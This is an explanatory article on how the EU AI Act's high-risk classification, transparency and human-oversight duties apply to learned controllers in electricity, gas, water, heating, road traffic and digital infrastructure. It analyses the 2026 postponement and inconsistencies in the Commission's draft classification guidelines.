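# EU AI Act duties of transparency and human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure

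## The law and the control room

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each class. The high-risk class includes some of the software that helps run electricity, gas, water and heating supply, road traffic, and digital infrastructure such as data centres. Suppliers of this software will have to tell the infrastructure company what the software can and cannot do, and build it so that people can oversee it. In practice those people are mostly control room operators, who monitor the network on screens and step in when something goes wrong. The duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned.

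### Layers of control

Infrastructure companies control their networks in layers, which differ mainly in speed and in how much of the network each one covers.

Protection devices act fastest. A protection relay on a power line measures current and voltage, and when the values match those of a short circuit it opens a circuit breaker, typically within a fraction of a second. A relief valve on a gas main may need no electronics, because excess pressure lifts a spring-loaded disc and lets gas escape. At a road junction, a separate monitor checks the signal lamps and takes the junction out of normal operation if two conflicting directions show green at once. These devices act on local measurements without approval from the control room. Engineers usually keep them separate from the rest of the control system so that a fault elsewhere does not disable them.

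Above protection come automatic controllers. A controller is software that sets or changes the state of physical equipment, and most controllers have the modest job of holding some quantity near a target. Suppose that a water company wants a pressure of 5 bar in a district main. Its controller measures the pressure at short intervals, compares it with the target and adjusts a pump. The simplest rule for doing so is proportional:

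change in pump speed = K × (target pressure − measured pressure)

If K is 100 revolutions per minute per bar, and the measured pressure is 4.6 bar, the controller speeds up the pump by 40 revolutions per minute. Controllers in real plants often add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing, but an engineer can still write the rule on one line and work out by hand what it will do.

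Optimisation and forecasting software covers a longer period, from minutes to days ahead. It predicts tomorrow's demand or the output of wind farms and works out which power stations or pumps should run and when. The result goes either straight to the automatic controllers as new targets or to an operator as a proposed plan.

Operators supervise all of this from the control room. A supervisory system collects measurements from the network, displays them, raises an alarm when a value leaves its normal band, and lets the operator open a breaker or close a valve remotely. One room may cover thousands of devices, more than anyone can watch, so operators depend on alarms to direct their attention. They spend much of a quiet shift checking that the automation is working as expected.

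Each layer can partly make up for failures in the others. If a controller drives a pump too hard, for example, a relief valve limits the pressure. But a protection device guards only against the conditions its designers chose, such as too much current or pressure. A controller that drains a reservoir overnight while keeping every pressure within limits may not trip any device. Protection can also interrupt service when it works, because a relay saves a power line by disconnecting it, and some customers may lose their supply.

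### Learned controllers

A learned controller derives its rule from data. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, often a neural network, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs match good past operation or score well in a simulation. The programmed rule in the water example has one number, K, which has a meaning. A learned controller for the same pump might combine the pressure at forty sites, the hour, the weather and the price of electricity through a hundred thousand numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

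A learned controller is attractive because it can exploit patterns that no engineer has written down and weigh far more measurements at once than a hand-written rule usually does. But the company can no longer read the rule, so engineers generally have to run the controller to find out what it will do in a given situation. The European Commission's overview of the law, its *AI Act* page, notes that the reasons behind an AI system's output often cannot be established. Its examples are job applications and public benefits, where the worry is unfair treatment. In a control room the difficulty is more immediate, because the operator may have to decide within minutes whether an odd-looking command is a good one or a mistake.

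The Act's definition of an AI system is wider than "learned controller". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system operates with some degree of autonomy and may or may not adapt after deployment, so a model whose parameters are frozen still counts. The definition therefore covers demand forecasts and advisory tools as well as software that moves valves. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every software application or automated decision-making system falls within the Act, and a fixed proportional rule of the kind above is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

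A learned controller can fail in three ways. It can take a wrong action, such as slowing a pump when demand is rising or discharging a battery into a grid that already has too much power. The effect on the equipment eventually shows up in a measurement. If companies run the same model in an advisory mode, where it proposes actions for an operator to carry out, it can make a wrong recommendation, which does no harm until somebody follows it. The model can also fail to respond, as when a leak detector misses a leak or a controller sends no command when it should react to falling pressure. Operators can find this failure hard to notice because a screen with no alarm looks the same whether the network is healthy or the detector has missed something.

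Programmed controllers fail in all these ways too, through bugs, badly chosen settings or broken sensors. They differ from learned controllers when conditions move outside anything the developers foresaw. An engineer can trace a programmed rule and see where it stops making sense. A learned controller that meets conditions absent from its training data will usually still return a number, which may look normal, and it will give no error message unless the developers have added a check for unfamiliar input.

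### How the Act is built

The Commission's overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act has banned nine practices since the 2026 amendment, including social scoring. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, the second level, only if they meet a set of requirements. Systems at the third level carry limited disclosure duties. The rest, which the Commission considers the majority, pose little or no risk.

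An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one (broadly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property). The European Commission explains that the product must also need an assessment by an outside body. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, border control and critical infrastructure. According to the Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure*, critical infrastructure is listed because the failure of a safety component there could endanger lives and health and appreciably disrupt social and economic life.

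The duties fall on two main parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the infrastructure company that uses the system under its own authority. Often these are a software vendor and a utility, but one company can be both. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a grid company that trains its own forecasting model and runs it under its own name is also a provider. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market.

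In the Act, "operator" is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and other companies in the supply chain. Engineers use the same word for the person on shift in a control room, whom the Act includes among the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

Section 1 of the Act's third chapter determines which AI systems are high-risk. Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) sets out the requirements for those systems, on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Section 3 sets out companies' obligations, including the provider's obligation to ensure that the system meets those requirements and the deployer's obligations when using it. Later parts cover standards, assessment and enforcement. Everything after Section 1 depends on the classification. If a learned controller in a control room is not an AI system as the Act defines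 it, or is not high-risk, the requirements for high-risk systems do not bind its provider, however much the network relies on it.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 13* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. *Article 14* requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard its output and to halt it.

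### The timetable and the postponement

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service on EU affairs, the European Parliament endorsed the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did so on 21 May. The two institutions signed it on 13 June and published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply from different dates. Under the original Article 113, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, including the duties for the uses in Annex III. The rules for AI in regulated products were to follow a year later.

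Lawmakers changed those dates shortly before the first of them arrived. The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June; the regulation bears the date of 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. (A research briefing, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher has since updated, gives 29 May as the day of adoption. The regulation's own dates are the ones to rely on.)

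Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, a delay of twelve months. An infrastructure company may have to work with both dates. A learned controller that serves as a safety component in the management of a gas network falls under the earlier date, while AI inside regulated equipment on the same network may fall under the later one. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

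In the recitals, which give the reasons for the regulation, the European Union's legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and other guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the Act. The standards are meant to show providers how to comply in practice. The legislators concluded that keeping the old date would endanger the effective application of the duties and raise compliance costs by more than was justified. The European Commission had reached a similar view after a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of small and medium-sized firms and a "reality check" in which companies described their experience so far.

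None of these reasons is an objection to the duties themselves. Articles 13 and 14 kept their wording, and the legislators wrote that they did not mean to lower the level of protection. But the delay does reduce protection in control rooms, because until December 2027 a company can install a learned controller without receiving the information or the means of oversight that the two articles would require. The legislators asked the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but the duties begin on the new dates whether or not those measures and the standards are finished.

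Some of the Act already binds infrastructure companies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that national enforcement of the rules on AI literacy began on 2 August 2026. Article 4, as amended in 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account what the staff know and where they use the system. This includes operators who work with an AI tool today. The duty is weak because companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 50, on transparency, also began to apply in August 2026, but it covers matters such as marking AI-generated content. It has little to do with Article 13, which requires providers to be transparent to the companies that use their systems.

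No infrastructure company has yet had to comply with Articles 13 and 14, so there is no record of how these articles work in a control room. The available evidence is the legal text, draft guidelines and standards, experiments with people who supervise automation, and past infrastructure failures. This evidence bears on two questions, which can have different answers. When a learned controller fails, can the operators on duty understand that it is failing, and how? Can they interrupt it soon enough, and without causing a worse failure in the network it was running?

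## How the Act decides that an infrastructure system is high-risk

The provider must decide whether an AI system is high-risk before selling it in the EU or putting it into service. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can later overrule that decision. An AI system for critical infrastructure is high-risk if it works in one of the six areas in Annex III, point 2, is a safety component there, is used by a designated critical entity, and does not fall under an exception in Article 6(3).

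The fullest guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026 to help companies and authorities apply Article 6 consistently. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's blog post, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In early September the Commission's help-desk page still described the guidelines as a draft. By then the 2026 amendment had changed the definition of a safety component, so parts of the draft are out of date.

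Much of the test depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns providers against vague descriptions. If a company markets a forecasting tool for any industrial process and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the brochures show the tool running a water network.

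Requiring human approval does not change a system's class either. A learned controller that sends every command to an operator for confirmation has the same purpose as one that acts alone, and the European Commission regards human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status.

### The six areas

Annex III is a closed list. The Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. To settle what each area covers, the European Commission borrows a list of essential services from Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450, which it adopted under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the EU law on the resilience of organisations that provide essential services. The areas cover the following:

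- Electricity: generation, transmission, distribution, supply and storage, as well as market operation, demand response (customers shifting their consumption to help the grid) and aggregation (pooling many small producers or consumers). Hydrogen is outside.
- Gas: production, purchase, refining, treatment, storage, transmission, distribution and supply, and the operation of liquefied natural gas systems. Oil is outside.
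- Water: the supply and distribution of drinking water, and the collection, treatment and disposal of waste water, unless this work is a non-essential part of the company's business.
- Heating: district heating and district cooling.
- Road traffic: traffic management and control, and intelligent transport systems, which use communications technology to inform drivers and manage traffic. Waterways are outside.
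- Digital infrastructure: internet exchange points, domain name services other than root name servers, top-level domain registries, cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, trust services such as electronic signatures, and public communications networks and services.

A system falls within an area if its intended use is in the plant, network or equipment that one of these services needs. The Commission's draft includes sewage, although Annex III mentions only water supply. AI that acts as a safety component in nuclear energy production is not covered, because the Directive leaves nuclear matters to other treaties and laws, but AI in a nuclear power station's electricity components could be covered.

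A system outside the areas on this list can still be high-risk. Rail and civil aviation are not among the six areas, but AI used there may be high-risk under Article 6(1) as part of a regulated product. The same may be true of AI in a household gas boiler, which is not part of district heating, because the EU's law on gas appliances is one of the product laws in Annex I.

### What makes a safety component

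Far more systems work in these areas than the lawmakers wanted to regulate, so the second question decides most cases. Article 3(14) sets out two tests, and a component needs to meet only one. Under the first, it fulfils a safety function. The 2026 amendment added a definition of that term, which requires the component's intended purpose to be preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under the second, the component's failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property, whatever its purpose.

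The European Commission explains the two limbs of the "safety component" definition in its chapter on regulated products. The first depends on whether the provider intends the system to serve a safety function, as shown by its instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so the provider has a good deal of control over the outcome. The second depends on the consequences of failure, as shown by the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. The Commission's example is an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the optimiser is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only plans the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

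In this chapter, the Commission counts not only crashes as failures but also missed detections, false alarms, loss of service, late responses and gradual drift in performance. A learned controller can therefore meet the second limb by sending no command when it should react, as well as by sending a wrong one. The danger must be more than theoretical, however, and financial loss, reputational harm, inconvenience and minor drops in service quality do not count.

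For critical infrastructure the Commission adds a narrower test. Recital 55, as the European Commission summarises it, is concerned with disruption to society as well as danger to life. In the draft, however, the Commission concentrates on physical harm. It asks whether the AI system itself directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by reducing, preventing, controlling or mitigating a risk to people or property. Paragraph 184 of the draft limits the category of safety component to systems that perform one of six functions:

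1. They monitor the infrastructure and detect situations that could lead directly to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in a plant.
2. They detect a need for maintenance or inspection, such as a worn part, where neglecting the work could directly put the infrastructure and people at risk.
3. They prevent harm, for instance by stopping equipment from starting when its behaviour is abnormal.
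4. They control or limit possible harm by adjusting how the equipment works.
5. They reduce the consequences when a dangerous condition arises, for instance by triggering a safe stop.
6. They control or supervise another system that performs a safety function.

A leak detector fits the first function fairly easily. A learned controller most likely falls under the fourth, but only if the provider built it to limit harm as well as to run the pump. The Commission excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise, and components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties. The word "directly" appears in almost every function, but the Commission never says exactly how direct the link between the AI system and the harm must be.

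### Where the draft no longer matches the law

Besides defining a safety function, the 2026 amendment inserted three paragraphs into Article 6, two of which matter for infrastructure. Under paragraph 1a, AI systems do not qualify as safety components if they are used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

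According to the European Parliament's summary of the change, products whose AI functions only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically face the high-risk duties, provided that a failure poses no health or safety risk. The law firm DLA Piper reads the change the same way. Both mainly discuss AI inside products, but paragraph 1a applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", which includes Annex III.

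The draft chapter on critical infrastructure has no counterpart to paragraph 1b. For example, a water company might use a learned controller whose only declared purpose is to cut the electricity bill for its pumps. If the controller lets the pressure fall too far, polluted groundwater can seep into the mains through cracked joints. Under the draft, the controller is not a safety component, because it optimises and performs none of the six functions. Under the amended Act, the provider must also consider what happens when the controller fails, and paragraph 1b makes it a safety component if people could drink polluted water as a result.

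The Commission's narrower reading has some support in Annex III, which covers AI systems "intended to be used" as safety components. A provider whose aim is to save electricity can say that it never intended that use. But Article 6(1) contains the same phrase for regulated products, and there the Commission applies the failure limb, as the gas appliance shows. Article 3(14) defines "safety component" once, for the whole Act, so it is hard to see why a dangerous optimiser should count in a boiler but not in a city's water supply, especially since the amendment. A provider that relies on paragraph 184 alone could easily misclassify the water-supply optimiser.

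The new text creates uncertainty about danger to property, which Article 3(14) covers but paragraph 1b, which mentions only health and safety, does not. An optimiser that could wreck an expensive turbine in an empty building seems to meet the second limb of the definition, because its failure endangers property. Yet paragraph 1a may exclude it, and paragraph 1b does not clearly bring it back. The final guidelines could resolve this.

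Two other passages in the draft are out of date, though they matter less. The Commission quotes Article 3(14) without the new sentence on safety functions, although its own explanation of the term almost matches that sentence. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for exempting systems already on the market, but the amendment moved that cut-off to the date the duties begin.

### Backup systems and cybersecurity tools

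In paragraph 186 of the draft, the European Commission says that anyone classifying a system should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. For example, if a spring-loaded relief valve would release excess pressure whatever an AI controller did, the controller's failure is less likely to hurt anyone, and the case for calling the controller a safety component is weaker.

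This makes sense under the failure limb, which concerns what would happen if the AI system went wrong. It fits the first limb badly, because a system whose purpose is to detect gas leaks has that purpose whether or not the company has installed a second detector. The Commission also does not say in this paragraph how reliable the backup must be, whether it must cover every way in which the AI system can fail, or whether an operator with a manual valve counts as one. Almost every network has protection devices, so a provider that read the paragraph loosely could exclude nearly any controller. A careful provider would have to check that the backup guards against the particular failure. In the example above, a relief valve that opens at high pressure does not protect against low pressure.

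Under the draft, a tool used solely for cybersecurity falls outside Annex III, point 2. The Commission bases this on recital 55. Its examples are a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers), software that learns new attack patterns, software that helps detect unauthorised access, and a filter for suspicious email addresses. This exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. In regulated products, the Commission notes, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property.

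The word "solely" leaves the status of some tools unclear. For example, a security system that blocks commands to a substation when it classifies them as malicious might mistakenly block a genuine command to disconnect a damaged line. The provider would call this a cybersecurity tool, but it controls which commands reach the equipment, and its failure could endanger people. Paragraph 1b of Article 6 makes no exception for security software, and a recital cannot override an article, so the provider would be unwise to rely on the label.

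### Designated critical entities

The third question is who uses the system. Article 3(62) takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which each member state identifies the organisations it regards as critical. The European Commission concludes that an AI system is high-risk under Annex III, point 2 only if the organisation using it is one of these critical entities. Other utilities can run the same software for the same purpose without triggering the duties for high-risk systems.

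The Commission's reading is an interpretation, and a court might reject it. The definition it sets out covers things, namely the assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems that an essential service needs. A pumping station can be necessary for a town's drinking water whether or not the government has put its owner on a list. But the reading gives a fairly clear boundary and keeps the burden away from small companies whose failure would affect few people.

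It also creates a practical problem for providers. A high-risk system must comply with the Act when the provider places it on the market, which may be before it has any customers. But whether it is high-risk depends on who its customers are, and member states do not necessarily publish which entities they have designated as critical. A vendor that sells the same pressure controller to two water companies could have a high-risk system at one and an ordinary system at the other, and might not know which is which. The Commission's wording does not resolve this, because it refers in some places to systems "used by" a critical entity and in others to systems "intended to be used by" one.

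The Commission answers that nobody needs to disclose anything. A vendor can build to the high-risk standard for all its customers. A critical entity can demand compliance in its tender documents or contract without saying why, and other companies may demand it too for security or liability reasons. Confidentiality is already common when infrastructure companies buy equipment.

This probably works when a large grid company is buying, since it can write its own terms. It is less reassuring for a small designated utility that buys a standard product and does not think to ask, because nothing in this arrangement obliges the vendor to find out. The utility could even end up with the provider's duties. The European Commission points out that under Article 25 a deployer takes on those duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Installing an ordinary controller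 as a safety component might be such a change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the utility, as the new provider, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a cautious provider has a good reason to put that restriction in every contract.

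### The Article 6(3) filter

A system that has passed the first three questions can still avoid the high-risk class. Article 6(3) exempts a system from Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the European Commission calls this the filter. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
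- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

If a system meets a condition, the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But the Commission wants the filter read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect people. The system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and it must not profile individuals. Profiling will seldom be an issue in a control room, though it might arise if software assessed how individual operators perform.

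Lawmakers evidently wrote the exemptions with decisions about people in mind, and the Commission's examples concern school places, visas and public benefits. Some control-room software would still fit. Software that puts handwritten inspection reports into a standard format performs a procedural task. Software that checks a finished maintenance plan and flags a contradiction improves completed work, but software that proposes a substantially different plan does not. A tool that recommends a specific action, such as closing a particular valve, cannot count as preparatory, because the Commission regards specific recommendations as decisive.

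A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless pieces. If several modules together influence a decision in a high-risk use, the Commission treats them as one system. This includes AI agents that coordinate their actions. A module that only reformats sensor data could therefore lose the exemption if its output feeds a controller that acts as a safety component.

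The filter will probably matter less for infrastructure than for recruitment or public benefits. A system that directly protects a network from physical harm nearly always influences what happens next, so it can hardly meet any of the conditions. A document sorter would meet them, but it is unlikely to be a safety component in the first place.

How a system leaves the high-risk class does affect what outsiders can find out, however. A provider that uses the filter must record its reasons before it sells the system, show them to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty. The Commission encourages companies buying AI systems to check the database. These duties apply to systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. On the Commission's account, a provider that concludes at the second question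 that its controller is not a safety component does not have to register anything, so a buyer has no entry to check. Authorities can still investigate, and if they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can order the provider to comply and fine it.

### A fire-alarm controller in a data centre

The test is easy to apply to an example from the European Commission, an AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre. Suppose the system combines smoke and heat readings with camera images, estimates whether a fire has started, sounds the alarm and cuts the power to the affected hall. It is an AI system because it infers its output from data. An ordinary alarm panel that reacts when smoke passes a fixed level is probably not an AI system, in which case the rest of the test would not apply.

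Cloud computing and data centre services both belong to digital infrastructure, which answers the first question. On the second, the provider built the controller to protect people and the building, and it performs at least two of the six safety functions by detecting a dangerous situation and limiting the consequences. Its failure would be dangerous, since a missed fire leaves people without a warning. It is neither an optimiser nor a cybersecurity tool. The centre may also have sprinklers or manual alarm buttons, which paragraph 186 would allow an assessor to consider. The Commission nevertheless classes the controller as a safety component because of its direct safety function, and does not mention backups.

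The third answer depends on whether a member state has designated the company as a critical entity. If not, the same controller in an identical building is outside Annex III, point 2, even though a fire there would be just as dangerous to the people inside. If so, the test continues to the fourth question, where the Commission says that none of the exceptions applies because the controller helps to prevent direct damage to the centre and harm to people. The controller at a designated company is therefore high-risk, and its provider must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15.

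## Which AI controllers fall outside the duties

The fire-alarm controller protects a building that would operate normally without it. Most control-room software instead sets pump speeds, balances generation against demand, or forecasts the next hour for operators. A mistake in such software can hurt people even though nobody bought it as a safety device. Whether its provider must comply with Articles 13 and 14 depends on how broadly the term "safety component" is interpreted, and the Commission's draft guidelines are inconsistent on this.

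### The Commission's examples

The European Commission lists systems it regards as high-risk and systems it does not for the six areas of infrastructure. It gives no high-risk example for gas or heating, and no example of an excluded system for water.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire-alarm control | Prediction of network load; handling of trouble tickets |
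| Road traffic | Software that adjusts traffic lights; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges; live translation between control centre and drivers | Traffic analytics that trigger no changes; predictive maintenance |
| Water | Pressure sensors; prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots in heating plants |
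| Electricity | Perimeter cameras and radar; anomaly detection that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; forecasts of grid imbalance |

In the European Commission's view, an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk because it limits physical harm to road users. An analytics platform that studies the same traffic in real time is not high-risk, because it supplies insights and does not directly trigger changes. This distinction makes sense up to a point, since an engineer can catch a wrong insight before it affects the junction, but a wrong command takes effect at once.

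However, the Commission applies its advice on backups unevenly. In its longer example of a traffic control system, it classes the system as high-risk and mentions head-on collisions when two streams of traffic cross, but it leaves out the junction's separate signal monitor, which normally guards against them. Yet it does not class a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

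The electricity examples are harder to tell apart. The high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as how to distribute load or when to shut down. The excluded system detects anomalies, predicts outages and warns the control centre, where an operator can then switch loads to prevent the outage. The European Commission excludes it because it is one precaution among several, is not essential for safe operation, and gives the operator more options without acting by itself. But the high-risk system does not act by itself either, and switching loads is surely a decision about load distribution.

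The Commission adds, correctly, that a false warning would not cause an outage. But this argument does not cover a system that fails to warn of a coming outage, and the Commission counts missed detections as failures in its chapter on regulated products.

Other examples raise the same doubt. According to the European Commission, patrol robots in heating plants have no safety function because they can only detect problems, not intervene. But an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a detector that spots heavy vehicles on a weak bridge cannot intervene either, and both are high-risk. The Commission's list of safety functions also begins with monitoring and detecting.

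The Commission also treats dispensable systems inconsistently. It excludes the traffic analytics and the road maintenance tool partly because traffic can function without them. It says that nobody needs the bridge detector to manage the bridge, but it also compares the detector to an emergency button, which is a reason for including it. It includes the translation tool because transport staff need it.

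Most of the examples fit a reading in which a system is high-risk if safe operation depends on its output, and not if other equipment or procedures cover the same danger. On this reading, the grid detector is high-risk because operators rely on it for critical decisions, while the outage warnings are not high-risk, since the control centre has other ways to anticipate problems. But this depends on the deployer's equipment and habits, which the provider may not know when it classifies the system. If operators come to rely on a warning tool so heavily that the company retires its older alarms, the tool would matter much more for safety, even though its provider had changed nothing.

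### Advice, commands and paragraph 70

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, only a system's intended purpose determines whether Annex III covers it, and human involvement has no effect. Yet the European Commission cites human involvement among its reasons for excluding several electricity tools. One tool only informs the control centre's decisions, and a human operator checks the findings of another. A third forecasts grid imbalances over intervals such as 15 minutes under a worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction of this system could mislead the grid company and the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but excludes it because it sees no direct link to the harm.

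The Commission could answer that informing people and controlling equipment are different purposes, whether or not a human is involved. This works for a demand forecast, which informs many decisions without dictating any, but not for a specific command. Suppose a city buys software that adjusts traffic lights, and the vendor adds a button for an operator to confirm each change. Under paragraph 70, the system stays high-risk because its purpose is still to control the lights. By the reasoning in the analytics example, it would not be high-risk because it no longer directly triggers any change. Operators who confirm hundreds of changes a day are unlikely to examine each one closely, so the button adds much less protection than the change in classification would suggest.

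The final guidelines could avoid this conflict by classifying software by the content of its output. Software that produces an instruction, such as twenty more seconds of green for the northbound road, would have the purpose of controlling the junction regardless of who carries out the instruction, while software that reports the queue length would have the purpose of informing. The Commission already treats specific recommendations as decisive when it applies the exemptions in Article 6(3). This rule would not distinguish between the two grid detectors, since both only describe the state of the network, so the Commission would have to say how much reliance is enough for them.

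### The "not necessary" argument

The examples leave out the software on which a network depends most, which is the controller that keeps it running from second to second. The European power grid operates at a frequency close to 50 hertz. When demand exceeds generation, the rotating machines in power stations slow down and the frequency falls. Controllers at power stations and batteries respond by raising their output, and the simplest rule for doing so is again proportional:

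change in output = K × (50 hertz − measured frequency)

If K is 200 megawatts per hertz and the frequency drops to 49.9 hertz, the controller adds 20 megawatts. Other controllers keep the voltage within its permitted band. Suppose a grid company replaces many of these fixed rules with one learned controller that coordinates a whole region's batteries and power stations.

This controller arguably cannot be high-risk. Recital 55, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A grid cannot function without frequency and voltage control, so on this reading its main controller is not a safety component. Since Annex III covers only safety components, the duties for high-risk systems would not apply. The same argument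 would work for the main pressure controller of a gas or water network.

The distinction behind the argument has a sound basis in engineering. A machine's motor control makes it work, its emergency stop protects people from it, and engineers usually build and test the two separately. Electricity law also has its own rules on frequency and voltage, so main control would still be regulated if the AI Act did not cover it. But those rules mostly concern how the grid must perform. They were not written with trained models in mind and would give an operator little help in knowing when a model becomes unreliable.

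The argument also gives odd results for a company that keeps a fallback, which is a control method that takes over when the AI system is off. With a programmed fallback, the grid can function without the learned controller, so recital 55 would allow the controller to count as a safety component. Without a fallback, the learned controller is necessary and drops out of the Act's high-risk class, so the company that took the greater risk would have the lighter duties. Under paragraph 186 of the draft, by contrast, a backup that could prevent the harm counts against high-risk status. A provider could therefore claim to be outside the duties with or without a fallback, by using whichever argument suited it.

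### The failure limb and the amended law

The case against the "not necessary" argument starts from the failure limb of Article 3(14). Recital 55's description fits components with a protective purpose, but does not mention those that qualify only because their failure is dangerous. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that the failure limb captures systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. A main frequency controller is a strong example, and a recital cannot remove the failure limb from the definition.

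The argument is also hard to reconcile with the recital's concern about large-scale danger and disruption. It would be strange if legislators had meant to cover an extra alarm on a bridge but exclude a controller whose failure could black out a region.

The European Commission does not apply the phrase "not necessary" strictly. It counts AI that controls a junction's lights or reads the pressure for a pump as high-risk, even though the lights cannot change without a controller and a pump that responds to pressure needs a pressure reading. The translation tool among its examples is high-risk precisely because people need it. These examples weaken the "not necessary" argument, although the Commission nowhere rejects it.

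Under the 2026 amendment, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider chose, so the provider of a frequency controller can say that its product merely balances the grid. But Article 6(1b) of the amended text covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for those the network needs in order to function. Nor does it require a direct link to the harm, as the Commission's list of six functions does. The main controller of a region's grid is therefore more likely than not to be high-risk under the amended text.

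A provider could still contest the classification on the facts, because the failure must be one that "would endanger" people. Hundreds of devices share the work of frequency control, so one faulty battery controller would make little difference to a large grid, but a fault in a controller that coordinates them all could have a much larger effect. Protection relays may disconnect equipment before it is damaged, but the resulting blackout can endanger patients who depend on electrical equipment at home and people in unheated buildings. Providers would also point to the words "intended to be used as safety components" in Annex III, which the amendment did not change. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether those words limit the part of the definition that covers failures.

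### How wide the scope should be

The Commission's 2021 proposal put AI for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity on the high-risk list. *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure*, an article from the digital policy news service Digital Watch, reported that members of the European Parliament saw a need to distinguish the system that manages the infrastructure from the safety component, and were working on a proposal to do so. The final Act added digital infrastructure to the list. It covers only safety components "in the management and operation" of infrastructure, so its wording still combines management and safety.

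The European Commission argues on grounds of proportionality that only a limited set of uses within the eight areas of Annex III should be high-risk, so that most AI systems in those areas avoid unnecessary burdens. It also expects the requirements for high-risk systems to increase trust and encourage companies to adopt AI in sensitive areas.

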